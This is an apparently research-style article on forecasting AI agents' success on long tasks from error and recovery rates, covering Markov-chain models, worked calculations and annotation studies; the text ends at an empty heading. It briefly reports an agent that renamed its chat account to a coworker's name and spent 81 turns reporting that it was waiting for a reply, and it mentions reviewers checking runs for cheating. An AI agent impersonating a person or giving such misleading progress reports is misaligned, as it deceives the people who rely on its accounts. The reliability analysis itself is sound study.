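# Predicting AI agents' success on long tasks from error and recovery rates measured on short tasks

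## What is being predicted and from what

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. The software gives the model its instructions, carries out the action the model picks, such as running a command or opening a web page, then returns the result and prompts it for the next action. A *step* is one turn of this loop, usually some reasoning and one action. A *run* is one attempt at one task, with its step-by-step record. A small bug fix may take an agent ten steps and a large program several hundred. Someone considering giving an agent the large program wants to know how often such a run would succeed, but usually has plentiful evidence only from short runs.

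Long runs are scarce because they are expensive. A run of 200 steps costs roughly as much as ten runs of 20 steps but yields one success or failure instead of ten. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of new AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it makes six runs on each of its tasks, about 1,000 in all. This takes one to two weeks, partly because the test software breaks down and partly because people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. Long tasks are scarce too. In March 2026 METR's collection held about 230 tasks, and none would take a human expert more than 30 hours, according to METR (2026). In May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By November METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities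 most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

### Three states and the rates between them

Forecasting an agent's success requires a precise definition of how runs go wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) borrows two terms from the engineering of dependable computers: an *error*, which is a deviation in the state of the work, and a *failure*, which is a breach of what the task required. An agent that sends a tool a malformed request, reads the error message and sends a correct request has made an error and recovered without a failure.

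Errors can also go uncorrected for many steps. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. Each of those reports looks harmless by itself, but the run had already gone wrong, and for most of that time the agent could still have saved the task by messaging the right person.

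A simple model needs three states to cover such cases. At each step, the run is in one of these states, and it moves between them with fixed probabilities.

| State | Meaning | What can happen at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| On track | The run contains no uncorrected error | The agent makes an error (chance *q*), or the run stays on track |
| In error | The run contains an error that the agent can still correct | The agent recovers (chance *r*), the run fails for good (chance *b*), or it stays in error |
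| Failed | Nothing can undo the failure | The run stays failed |

The three chances are the *error rate* *q*, the *recovery rate* *r* and the *loss rate* *b*, together called the *transition rates*. A run succeeds if it is on track when it ends. The run with the renamed account ended in error, so it counts as unsuccessful, even though a few more steps might have put it back on track.

The middle state is needed because agents are much more likely to make a mistake right after making one. In software tasks, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, according to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026). A single error rate would average over the two situations and be inaccurate for both.

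This kind of model is a Markov chain, which assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. A forecast from short tasks also needs time-homogeneity, meaning that the error and recovery rates stay the same throughout the run. Together these are strong assumptions. An agent that has been on track for 500 steps must be exactly as likely to make an error at the next step as one that has been on track for five, and an agent in error must have the same chance of recovering whether it made the mistake one step ago or eighty.

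Language models give some reason to doubt this. At each step, the model's input includes as much of the run so far as fits in its context window, so an old mistake can affect a new decision even after the agent has corrected it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models step-by-step reasoning as a Markov chain and accordingly presents the chain as a modelling choice that needs support from data.

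This assumption can be tested. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a Markov chain to agents' records and includes two checks. The first compares the chain with one in which the next state depends on the last two states instead of one. The second compares the predicted and observed times at which runs end, which can reveal rates that drift during a run. If either check fails, the paper recommends dividing the records into more uniform groups before counting. However, checks on 20-step runs can only reveal drift that appears within 20 steps.

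### The product forecast

The simplest forecast, called the *product forecast*, leaves out recovery. If each step goes right with probability *p*, and a task has *N* steps that must all go right, the chance of success is *p*^*N*. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time, and Wang and colleagues note that its chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps. A forecaster can also divide a task into longer parts, measure success on each part separately, and multiply the results.

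It depends on three assumptions:

- The error rate is constant. Step 90 is no harder than step 3, and one task is no harder per step than another.
- Errors are independent. A mistake at one step makes a mistake at the next neither more nor less likely.
- There is no recovery. One error anywhere sinks the run.

The chance of getting through *N* steps without failing always equals the product of the chances of getting through each step, given that all earlier steps succeeded. Wang and colleagues write this rule in terms of the *hazard*, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. A forecast that uses the same per-step success rate from short tasks for all *N* steps will be too low if the hazard falls as a run goes on, perhaps because the runs on difficult tasks have already failed, and too high if it rises.

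The formula is best known from an argument against language models in general. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied it to tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one after another. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) calls this problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

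In the interview in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption", and the trade site PPC Land reported that his slides for a September 2025 seminar stated this assumption beside the formula. The interviewer also came close to asking about recovery, suggesting that training on mostly true text might pull an answer back towards the truth. LeCun disagreed, saying that there are far too many possible prompts for training to cover.

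Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra but questions its assumptions. With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a fully correct output halves about every 70 tokens; at 0.1%, it halves about every 700. Both figures assume a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery from mistakes. Miranda doubts that these conditions hold for a trained model working with a verifier, a program that rejects invalid output so that the model can try again. Miranda instead proposes a chain with two states, one for output that is still sound and one for output that has gone wrong, with some chance of returning from the second to the first. The post suggests testing whether this chain or the constant-error calculation better fits the curve of success against length, but it reports no result.

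A recoverable chain is a natural rival to LeCun's formula because it differs only in its recovery rate. When that rate is zero, the chain reduces to the formula, so we can use data to choose between them. Suppose the error rate is 1% per step and an agent in error has a 25% chance of recovering at each step. After 100 steps, the two-state chain gives the agent a 96% chance of being on track, while the product forecast gives 37%. The chain's figure hardly falls on longer tasks. Adding the third state in the table above brings the decline back, since a run that keeps making errors will eventually fail to recover from one. The speed of the decline depends on all three rates (the formulas are given with the forecast).

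The move from tokens to steps also matters. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) says the independent-error model fails because much of what a language model writes is easy to get right, and a text's coherence depends mostly on a small share of key tokens. Agents' steps may be just as uneven. Choosing a plan and listing the files in a folder each count as one step, but they hardly carry the same risk. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". That seems right, since the model is easy to calculate and its wrong predictions are informative.

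### Fitting short tasks and forecasting long ones

A good fit to the short runs is much weaker evidence for choosing between such models than it looks. Three invented agents, each with a different pattern of failure, illustrate this.

| Chance of failing for good at each step | Success at 10 steps | Success at 20 steps | Success at 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% at every step | 90% | 82% | 13% |
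| Zero on half of the tasks, 2.2% on the other half | 90% | 82% | 51% |
| 0.9% at the first step, rising by 0.01 percentage points per step | 91% | 82% | 2% |

With 100 runs, a measured success rate near 82% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a test of that size could not tell these agents apart at 10 or 20 steps. That would take many thousands of runs. At 200 steps, however, the second agent succeeds more than twenty times as often as the third. The features that separate them, a difference between tasks and a slow drift in the hazard, are almost undetectable in short runs.

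Real agents have shown the same pattern. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of dependent operations in business software. Each chain is made of segments that the agents also attempt separately. For chains of two segments, the product forecast and the observed success rate were both about 84% and differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. That average hid larger errors in individual test environments, which cancelled out. For chains of 20 segments, the forecast was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%, a gap that the two-segment average did not reveal.

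Statisticians often fit a model to part of their data and test it on the rest, which guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples. This does not solve the problem if both parts contain runs of the same length, because the test then shows only that the model can predict more runs of that length. All three patterns in the table would pass such a test.

One motivating case in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* is a company that has tested a refund agent and wants to know how reliable it would be with a larger budget of steps. The paper's validation fits the chain to half of the records in each of seven controlled collections and predicts the other half. The predicted and observed success curves never differ by more than 5.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that the chain describes runs like the ones it was fitted to, but answering the company's question requires data from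 longer runs. An *extrapolation test* compares a forecast fitted on short tasks with results on tasks longer than any used in the fit.

METR had a milder form of the problem near the edge of its own data. In the March 2026 analysis, several curves relating success to task length predicted held-out groups of tasks about equally well. But for Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model on this measure, reasonable choices of curve changed the estimated task length for 50% success by a factor of about 1.5, and the length for 80% success by a factor of two.

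### Steps and human time

A "longer" task can be one that takes an agent more steps or one that takes a person more time. METR uses human time as its measure of difficulty, not the time the agent spends. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. For example, they often write a program in one go that a person would build piece by piece. A task that takes a person twice as long may therefore need twice as many steps from an agent, or hardly any more.

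Steps are the natural unit for the three-state model, but a run can take more steps than its task requires. Wang and colleagues separate these two lengths because repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. Sorting finished runs by their number of steps would make long tasks look harder than they are, since some runs are long only because the agent was already struggling, so a forecaster has to set the length from the task before the run starts.

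The long tasks of interest are those in which later work builds on earlier work, such as debugging a complex system where each fix uncovers a new fault. Early errors can spread the most in these tasks. A series of separate jobs does not count as one long task. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems don't depend on each other.

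Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for agents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. It therefore rises much less from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in human time.

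## Measuring error and recovery rates on short tasks

To estimate the three rates, a forecaster chooses the states, labels each step with the state the agent was in when the step began, and counts the moves out of each state. Each rate is one of these counts divided by the number of steps that began in the same state. Most of the difficulty is in labeling the steps.

If an agent makes one error in a 20-step run, at step 7, and corrects it at step 10, then it starts steps 1 to 7 and 11 to 20 on track and steps 8 to 10 in error. The run adds 17 on-track steps to the totals, with one error. It also adds three in-error steps, with one recovery at step 10 and two steps, 8 and 9, where the agent remained in error.

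Recoveries need to be measured as carefully as errors. Wang and colleagues use the same three states with invented rates, *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05. When they raise the recovery rate *r* from 0 to 0.25, the chance that a run has not permanently failed after 100 steps rises from about 10% to about 60%.

### What counts as an error and a recovery

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 runs of coding agents on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test in which agents work through a command line and a program checks the final state of the machine. The agents failed in 1,184 runs. A language model drafted labels for each failed run, and two people then read the full record and settled the labels. They marked three points in each failed run: the *decisive error*, which determined the failure; the step at which the run locked in, meaning that no correct recovery followed;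 and the first visible sign of trouble.

In one run, the agent had to enter a code repository before building a website. The command to enter it failed silently at step 2, and the agent took the lack of output for success, so it built the whole site in the wrong folder. The annotators put the lock-in at step 6, but nothing looked wrong until step 23, when a command's output showed that the folder was not a repository. In the three-state model, the run was in the error state at the start of steps 3 to 6 and in the failed state after step 6.

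It is debatable whether the run had truly failed at step 6, since the agent could presumably have moved its files later. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and define an unrecoverable error as one from which they did not see the agent recover. Their labels therefore put some runs in the failed state that the basic model would leave in the error state. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the median run length was 27 steps. The median gap between a run's decisive error and its lock-in was one step, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. These figures do not give a recovery rate, because every decisive error in a failed run ended in failure by definition. Calculating one would also require data on the errors that agents corrected.

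*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and uses a narrower definition. A step is an error if the agent makes a decision that changes the state of the work, is wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. Just reading a file therefore cannot be an error. Two annotators independently marked the first error in each run, and their agreement on its location had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study counts a run as recovered if it contains an error and still solves the task.

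The two studies calculate recovery rates from different sets of runs. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs in their Terminal-Bench study had recovered from at least one error. In the larger study, agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs with a first mistake. Dividing the roughly 433 successful runs with errors in the Terminal-Bench study by all its runs with errors, including the failed ones, gives about 27%, which is close to the larger study's rate.

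The two studies disagree mainly about how common errors are. Both groups took Terminal-Bench runs from the same earlier collection, among other sources. Under the narrower definition, 23% of successful runs on that benchmark contained an error, compared with 71% under the wider one. The studies also selected runs differently, but the definitions probably explain much of the gap. The wider definition includes small slips that agents soon fix, which raises both *q* and *r*. Either definition could support a good forecast, but combining *q* from one study with *r* from the other would not describe any actual agent.

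Labels on single steps also don't show whether the run as a whole is on track or in error, which are the states the model needs. In computer-use runs, the next step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one, a jump similar to the one in software. A step can be correct in itself while the run is still in error, as when the agent wrote the web pages in the wrong folder, so the remaining 42% (60% in software) can't be read as the recovery rate. In about 84% of the failed runs in these two areas, the last step was labelled correct, so a chain built directly from such labels would count most of those runs as on track when they ended.

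Final outcomes don't solve this either. The 30.5% is a chance per run and doesn't show how many steps a recovery took. Also, an agent that corrects its first error but fails because of a second is counted as never having recovered.

The model requires a record of each error from beginning to end. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides one for 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. For each error, the annotators wrote down what evidence would show that the error or the obstacle it caused was gone, and marked the first step at which that evidence appeared. They counted failed repairs as part of the same error, and a relapse after a real recovery as a new one. Two language models labelled the runs independently, and three researchers then checked every label. Agents recovered from 725 of the errors (54.8% of those in desktop tasks and 32.8% of those in web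 tasks). The median recovery took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks.

Final outcomes can still be used to check the labels. In the three-state model, a run should succeed if the agent corrects all its errors and fail if any remain. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they corrected every labelled error, and in 20.6% of those where they corrected none. So the annotators missed some errors or some recoveries, or some of the errors they labelled did not affect the result.

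*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports the opposite problem. In 588 failed runs, 43% of all failures, the annotators could not point to any single mistake. The basic model has no direct move from "on track" to "failed", so a forecaster must either find an error in such runs or add that move.

### Counting the moves in 100 runs

Suppose that an agent makes 100 runs on tasks of 20 steps, and that every run continues for 20 steps unless it fails for good first. Annotators label the steps and obtain these counts:

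| State when the step began | Steps | On track afterwards | In error afterwards | Failed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 1,850 | 1,813 | 37 | 0 |
| In error | 100 | 25 | 70 | 5 |

The rates are then:

- *q* = 37 / 1,850 = 0.02
- *r* = 25 / 100 = 0.25
- *b* = 5 / 100 = 0.05

An agent in error has a 70% chance of still being in error after the next step. These fractions are the maximum-likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed moves most probable.

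The counts have to add up, and checking that they do catches many labelling mistakes. All 100 runs started on track. Agents made 37 errors, recovered from 25 and failed for good after 5, so 7 runs were still in error at the end and 88 were on track, a measured success rate of 88%. The table holds 1,950 steps instead of 2,000 because the five failed runs stopped early, missing 50 steps in total.

Of the three rates, *b* is the least precise relative to its size. If the moves are independent, a 95% interval for *q* runs from about 1.4% to 2.7%, and one for *r* from about 17% to 35%. The interval for *b*, which rests on only five events, runs from about 1.6% to 11%, a sevenfold range. Two more failures would have raised *b* to 7%, and two fewer would have lowered it to 3%. The problem is worse for capable agents, which fail for good so rarely on short tasks that a hundred runs may contain no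 such failure. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many runs.

Labelling errors also distort the estimates. If annotators wrongly flag 1% of the correct on-track steps, they add 18 false errors to the 37 real ones, and the estimate of *q* rises from 2% to 3%. Most of these false errors would also look like recoveries at the next step, which would raise the estimate of *r*, so the two overestimates would partly cancel out in a forecast. Nothing similar offsets the error from missed final failures.

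*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tested six language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and none found the exact first mistake in more than a third of the failed software or computer-use runs. Newer models may well do better, but a forecaster who relies on one to label runs should check a sample of its labels by hand.

### Fitting a chain with TraceToChain

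*Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents TraceToChain, software that automates most of this procedure. The software processes a collection of run records as follows.

1. **Describe each step as numbers.** Simple rules can record which tool the agent used, whether it was retrying something and which error code came back. Alternatively, a language model can turn the agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers.
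2. **Group similar steps into states.** A clustering algorithm merges the most similar steps, then groups of steps, and the software picks the number of groups that gives the clearest separation. Typical groups are planning, calling a tool and retrying.
3. **Count the moves and smooth the counts.** The software adds one to the count of every possible move, then divides. If agents moved from state *i* to state *j* *c*<sub>ij</sub> times in *c*<sub>i</sub> moves out of *i*, and there are *m* groups plus the two endings, success and failure, the estimate is (*c*<sub>ij</sub> + 1) / (*c*<sub>i</sub> + *m* + 2).
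4. **Check whether one step of memory is enough.** The software also fits a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two. It compares the chains by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. With log-likelihoods ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ and parameter counts *k*₁ and *k*₂, it keeps the simpler chain if 2(*k*₂ − *k*₁) − 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) is above zero.
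5. **Check the timing of success.** A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the predicted and observed distributions of the number of steps to success. The chain passes if the *p*-value is above 0.05.
6. **Calculate intervals.** One method derives them from the smoothed counts. The other, a bootstrap, repeatedly draws whole runs at random from the collection, with replacement, and estimates the rates again each time.

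Both checks are necessary. On 15 simulated collections in which the next state depended on the last two states, the timing test rejected none of the chains and the memory test rejected all of them. The timing test also uses only successful runs, so it can detect a change in the failure rate only indirectly.

The automatic states group steps by what the agent is doing, so they differ from the three states of the basic model. For example, an agent waiting for a reply is doing the same thing whether it wrote to the right person or the wrong one. Using TraceToChain to estimate *q*, *r* and *b* would require replacing its first two stages with the human labels described above. The bootstrap would still be useful, because moves within a run are rarely independent and resampling whole runs accounts for that.

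The smoothing keeps a forecaster from treating a move as impossible just because a small sample didn't contain it. In the running example, it would change *b* only from 5% to 5.8% (6/103). But it would give the direct move from on track to failed, which nobody observed, a chance of 1 in 1,853 per step. That adds about 1% to the chance of failure over 20 on-track steps and about 10% over 200. A forecaster who believes this move cannot happen should set its probability to zero.

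The held-out test mentioned earlier, where the largest error was 0.053, used simulated runs in the style of seven agent frameworks. For each framework, the researchers generated 400 runs from a known chain, added noise and cut about 5% of the runs short. The predictions covered success by each step up to step 50. So the software can recover a chain from noisy records when a chain generated them. The researchers left testing on real benchmark runs to future work.

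The result does not test forecasts for longer tasks, since both halves had the same range of lengths and the simulation held the error and recovery rates fixed. TraceToChain also treats success as an ending that a run never leaves, so the predicted success rate can only rise as the number of steps grows. That suits predictions of how many more runs would finish if agents had more time for the same tasks. But on a task that needs ten times as many steps, the success rate would normally fall, because the agent has ten times as many opportunities to go wrong.

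### Choices that distort the rates

Dropping failed runs causes the most obvious error in the forecast. If someone removes the five failed runs from the example as unusable, *b* becomes zero, and the forecast will include no permanent failures, however long the task. Few people would do this on purpose, but failed runs are often the ones with incomplete records. Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs and discarded 1,197 that had ended abnormally or never finished. They attribute most of these to the test software, not the agents, and acknowledge that leaving out timeouts and incomplete runs may bias their results. This choice is reasonable for studying how agents behave, but risky for a forecast, because a run that times out has not succeeded.

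Keeping every run without checking why it ended is also risky. Wang and colleagues searched a public collection of failed runs and found that a content filter at the model's provider had crashed 26 of 58 runs by one system. In 25 of those cases, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. They recommend reporting such endings separately from agents' errors. A forecaster could measure the rate of these crashes separately and include it in the prediction if they would also happen in real use.

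An average pooled across easy and hard tasks may fit neither. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that, after a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of software tasks but only 19% of computer-use tasks. The pooled rate of 30.5% mostly reflects how many runs of each kind the collection contained. Pooling can also distort comparisons. Within each of these two areas, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as those that did not. In the pooled data, noticing a mistake seems to make recovery less likely, because agents noticed mistakes mostly in computer use, where they seldom recovered. It is safer to measure each kind of task separately and accept wider intervals, since differences between tasks can make forecasts for long tasks wrong even when the average rates are correct.

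Errors differ in the same way. With the rates in the example, an agent in the error state has a 30% chance of leaving it at each step, so the median recovery takes two steps, as Duan and colleagues found on desktop tasks. But their slowest desktop recovery took 78 steps, and under the example's rates the chance of an error lasting that long is less than one in a billion. Agents evidently fix some errors at once and others very slowly, if at all, whereas a chain with a single error state assigns every error the same recovery rate.

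Slow recoveries are also the ones a short run is most likely to miss. In the example, 7 of the 37 errors were still unresolved when the runs ended. Counting those seven as final failures would raise *b* from 5% to 12%. It is better to include their steps in the 100 in-error steps but count them as neither recoveries nor failures, as TraceToChain does for runs cut short.

*GTAGym* (2026), a test environment built on a commercial video game, takes the other approach. An agent has ten decisions to recover from its first error, and recordings that end before the outcome is clear count as no recovery. By this rule, agents recovered from 179 of 565 errors, or 31.7%. This score is clear and repeatable, but it is a lower bound on how often agents would have recovered with more time.

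Final failures can also fall outside the window. In the Terminal-Bench runs of Zhao and colleagues, half of the failures had not locked in until about step 12, and half gave no visible sign until about step 16. A 20-step limit would have cut off many of these runs before they showed any sign of failure, and the annotators would have counted their last steps as on track. Labelling with hindsight from the complete record corrects some of this for errors made early in a run, but neither that nor any number of 20-step runs can reveal a cause of failure that begins to act only after step 20.

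## Calculating the forecast for a longer task

The 100 runs in the example gave an error rate *q* of 0.02, a recovery rate *r* of 0.25 and a loss rate *b* of 0.05. If these rates hold beyond step 20, they determine the share of runs in each state at step 200, which can be calculated one step at a time.

All runs start on track. After one step, 98% are still on track and 2% are in error. After two steps, the share on track is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 96.54%, where the second term covers runs that made an error at the first step and corrected it at the second. Another 3.36% are in error, and 0.1% have failed for good.

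A matrix extends this calculation to any number of steps. It needs only the two states in which a run has not failed, because a failed run cannot recover.

| State before the step | On track afterwards | In error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| On track | 1 − *q* = 0.98 | *q* = 0.02 |
| In error | *r* = 0.25 | 1 − *r* − *b* = 0.70 |

The matrix is *Q* = [[1 − *q*, *q*], [*r*, 1 − *r* − *b*]]. Its second row adds up to 0.95 because 5% of the runs in error fail for good at each step. Multiplying *N* copies of *Q* together gives *Q*^*N*, which covers *N* steps. The top row of *Q*^*N* applies to a run that started on track. Its left entry is the chance that the run is on track after *N* steps, which is the forecast success rate. The sum of its two entries is the chance that the run has not failed for good.

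For 20 steps, the calculation gives 88.8% on track, 6.0% in error and 5.2% failed, close to the 88, 7 and 5 runs in the example. This agreement only checks the arithmetic, because the rates came from the same runs. For 200 steps, the calculation gives 50% on track, 3% in error and 46% failed. About 54% of the runs have not failed, including those still in error.

### The long-run hazard

A run cannot fail at its first step because it has to make an error first. The hazard, which is the chance that a run fails at a given step if it has not failed already, is therefore zero at the first step and 0.1% at the second. It rises as more runs are in error and levels off at 0.316% after about ten steps. By then, 6.3% of the surviving runs are in error at any time, and 5% of those fail at each step. The number of surviving runs is then multiplied by 0.9968 at each step.

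That factor is the larger of the matrix's two *eigenvalues*. An eigenvalue is a number by which a matrix scales a particular mix of states while leaving the proportions unchanged. For the larger eigenvalue, the mix is 93.7% on track and 6.3% in error. Once the runs reach this mix, each step removes the same fraction of the remaining runs, so their number halves about every 220 steps. The smaller eigenvalue, 0.683, determines how quickly the effect of starting on track wears off.

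The forecast for any length above about ten steps then takes one line:

- Chance of being on track ≈ 0.946 × 0.99684^*N*
- Chance of not having failed ≈ 1.010 × 0.99684^*N*

The long-run hazard also has a simple approximation. Write *h* for the hazard, so that the larger eigenvalue is 1 − *h*. The eigenvalue equation of *Q* becomes

*h*² − (*q* + *r* + *b*)*h* + *qb* = 0.

When *h* is small, *h*² is negligible, which leaves *h* ≈ *qb*/(*q* + *r* + *b*). If *q* is also small compared with *r* + *b*, this simplifies further to

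*h* ≈ *qb*/(*r* + *b*).

The short formula multiplies the chance of making an error by the share of errors that end in failure. An agent in error is five times as likely to recover (25%) as to fail (5%), so one error in six ends in failure. With a 2% chance of making an error, the formula gives 0.333%, slightly above the exact 0.316%. The longer formula gives 0.3125%.

The same reasoning gives the average number of steps before a run fails. An on-track agent makes an error about every 50 steps, and an error lasts 3.3 steps on average. One error in six is fatal, so the average run goes through six errors and lasts 320 steps, 300 on track and 20 in error. Half the runs fail within 220 steps, but the average is higher because some runs last much longer than most. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* obtains such averages for chains of any size from the inverse matrix (*I* − *Q*)^−1, where *I* is the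 identity matrix.

### Why the product forecasts are lower

A forecaster could also apply the product forecast to the same 100 runs in two ways. Multiplying the per-step rate over 200 steps gives 0.98^200, or 2%. Multiplying the success rate of 20-step runs over ten such runs gives 0.88^10, or 28%. If the chain is right, the true figure is 50%, and both forecasts are much too low.

The 2% is the chance of completing 200 steps without an error. The calculation treats every error as fatal, although only one in six is. In the chain, more than 95% of the runs that are on track at step 200 have made at least one error and corrected it.

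The 28% forecast allows for recovery within each block of 20 steps but not across the boundary between blocks. Of the twelve runs that were unsuccessful at step 20, five had failed for good and seven were in error but could still recover. If the task had continued, about six of those seven would have recovered before failing. Raising 0.88 to the tenth power counts all seven as lost and repeats this mistake at every boundary. Once the chain's failure rate has settled, only 6.1% of the surviving runs fail in each block of 20 steps, about half the 12% that the product forecast removes.

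Counting only the final failures instead gives 0.95^10, or 60%, as the chance of not having failed. This is closer to the chain's 54% but slightly too high, because it assumes that all surviving runs start each block on track, when about 6% of them carry over an error from the previous block.

Most of the gap between 28% and 50% comes from knowing which unsuccessful short runs could not have recovered. If annotators cannot tell these runs from ones that ended while the agent was still correcting an error, fitting a more complex model to their labels will not improve the forecast.

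### Whether recovery matters most

Recovery has a large effect in this model. Without it, the number of surviving runs in the example would eventually halve about every 34 steps instead of every 220. In their November 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that long-run survival in the three-state model "depends mainly on" the recovery rate. They base this on the calculation described earlier, in which raising *r* from 0 to 0.25 increases survival at 100 steps from about 10% to 60% and the share on track from about 5% to 60%.

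The formula does not support giving recovery first place. Halving *q* roughly halves the long-run hazard. Doubling *r* falls short of halving it, because *b* is also in the denominator. Starting from Wang and colleagues' rates with recovery included, changing each rate by a factor of two gives:

| Change | Not failed after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None (*q* = 0.03, *r* = 0.25, *b* = 0.05) | 64% |
| Halve the error rate | 79% |
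| Double the recovery rate | 77% |
| Halve the loss rate | 79% |

This ordering holds whatever numbers are chosen, because in the exact equation a small proportional change in *q* always changes the long-run hazard at least as much as the same proportional change in *r*.

The improvement in Wang and colleagues' calculation is large because the change in *r* is large. When *r* rises from 0 to 0.25, the share of errors that are fatal falls from 100% to one in six. An agent that never recovers but makes a sixth as many errors (0.5% per step instead of 3%) does about as well, with 67% of runs surviving 100 steps.

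Recovery could still be the best thing to work on if it is easier to improve than the error rate. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it, so there seems to be a lot of room for improvement. But in the 31% of runs where something did flag a problem, no response fully removed the error, so noticing more errors would raise *r* only if agents also got better at repairing them. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents notice and repair errors in general.

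### Exponential decline and levelling off

In the three-state chain, the share of surviving runs eventually declines exponentially as long as *q* and *b* are above zero, however good the recovery. If the agent in the example fails permanently at 5% of the steps it spends in error and recovers at all the others, then *r* = 0.95, the highest value possible with that loss rate. No error then lasts more than one step, but the number of surviving runs still halves about every 700 steps, and only 14% survive 2,000 steps.

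Adding more states, such as separate ones for planning, testing and retrying, or for shallow and deep errors, does not change this. If the rates are constant and failure is reachable from every live state, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is below one, and survival eventually shrinks by that factor per step. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves a general bound of this kind for the runs that have not yet ended. In its seven illustrative chains, the largest eigenvalue lies between 0.37 and 0.66, so nearly all runs end within about ten steps, far sooner than in the example, where the eigenvalue is 0.9968.

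Extra states can, however, delay the point at which the decline becomes steady. The example settles in about ten steps because errors end quickly. If some errors linger for 50 steps before proving fatal, the hazard will still be rising when a 20-step run ends, and a chain with a single error state will miss the rise. (Real success curves may also depart from exponential decline because rates change or tasks differ, which matters when a forecast misses.)

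Without a failed state, the long-run behaviour is completely different. Set *b* to zero, and runs move back and forth between on track and in error. Eventually as many runs make an error at each step as recover from one. If *s* is the share on track, that balance requires *sq* = (1 − *s*)*r*, so

*s* = *r*/(*q* + *r*).

With the example's *q* and *r*, the success rate levels off at 93% as the task gets longer. The starting state eventually stops mattering because its influence is multiplied by 1 − *q* − *r* = 0.73 at each step.

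This model suits work in which the agent can always try again. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, applied it to a language model that repeatedly checks and rewrites its solution to a mathematics problem. The language model can always rewrite a wrong solution again. If a rewrite is more likely to correct a wrong solution than to spoil a correct one, most solutions will be correct in the long run, even if both changes are rare. Liu and colleagues ran many of these sequences in parallel and took a majority vote on the answers. With this method, a model with eight billion parameters solved five of nine competition problems that it had failed with majority voting alone. One of them took 80 rounds and about 10 million tokens.

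In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether rates from one round of rewriting predict accuracy after several. They measured how often a model kept a correct answer and how often it replaced a wrong one with a correct one, then used these rates to predict accuracy over five rounds. Across eight models and eight sets of questions, the predicted curves closely matched the observed ones, and accuracy approached the predicted ceiling without passing it. When they changed the initial accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same, as the formula requires. When they added a perfect checker, so that correct answers were never lost (*q* = 0), accuracy rose towards 100%.

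This is encouraging evidence for forecasting from measured rates, but the conditions were favourable. Five rounds is a short extrapolation, and the models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo, are old. More importantly, the prompt at each round included only the latest of the model's answers. This guaranteed the Markov assumption, which may not hold for an agent that has its earlier steps in context. An agent's actions can also have effects that it cannot undo.

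The software around the model also affects whether a failed state exists. Liu and colleagues analyse an earlier system that accepts a solution after five successful checks in a row and gives up after ten unsuccessful ones. Both rules end the run, although the mathematics would allow another attempt. A limit on an agent's budget can also make a correctable error final.

### How uncertainty grows with length

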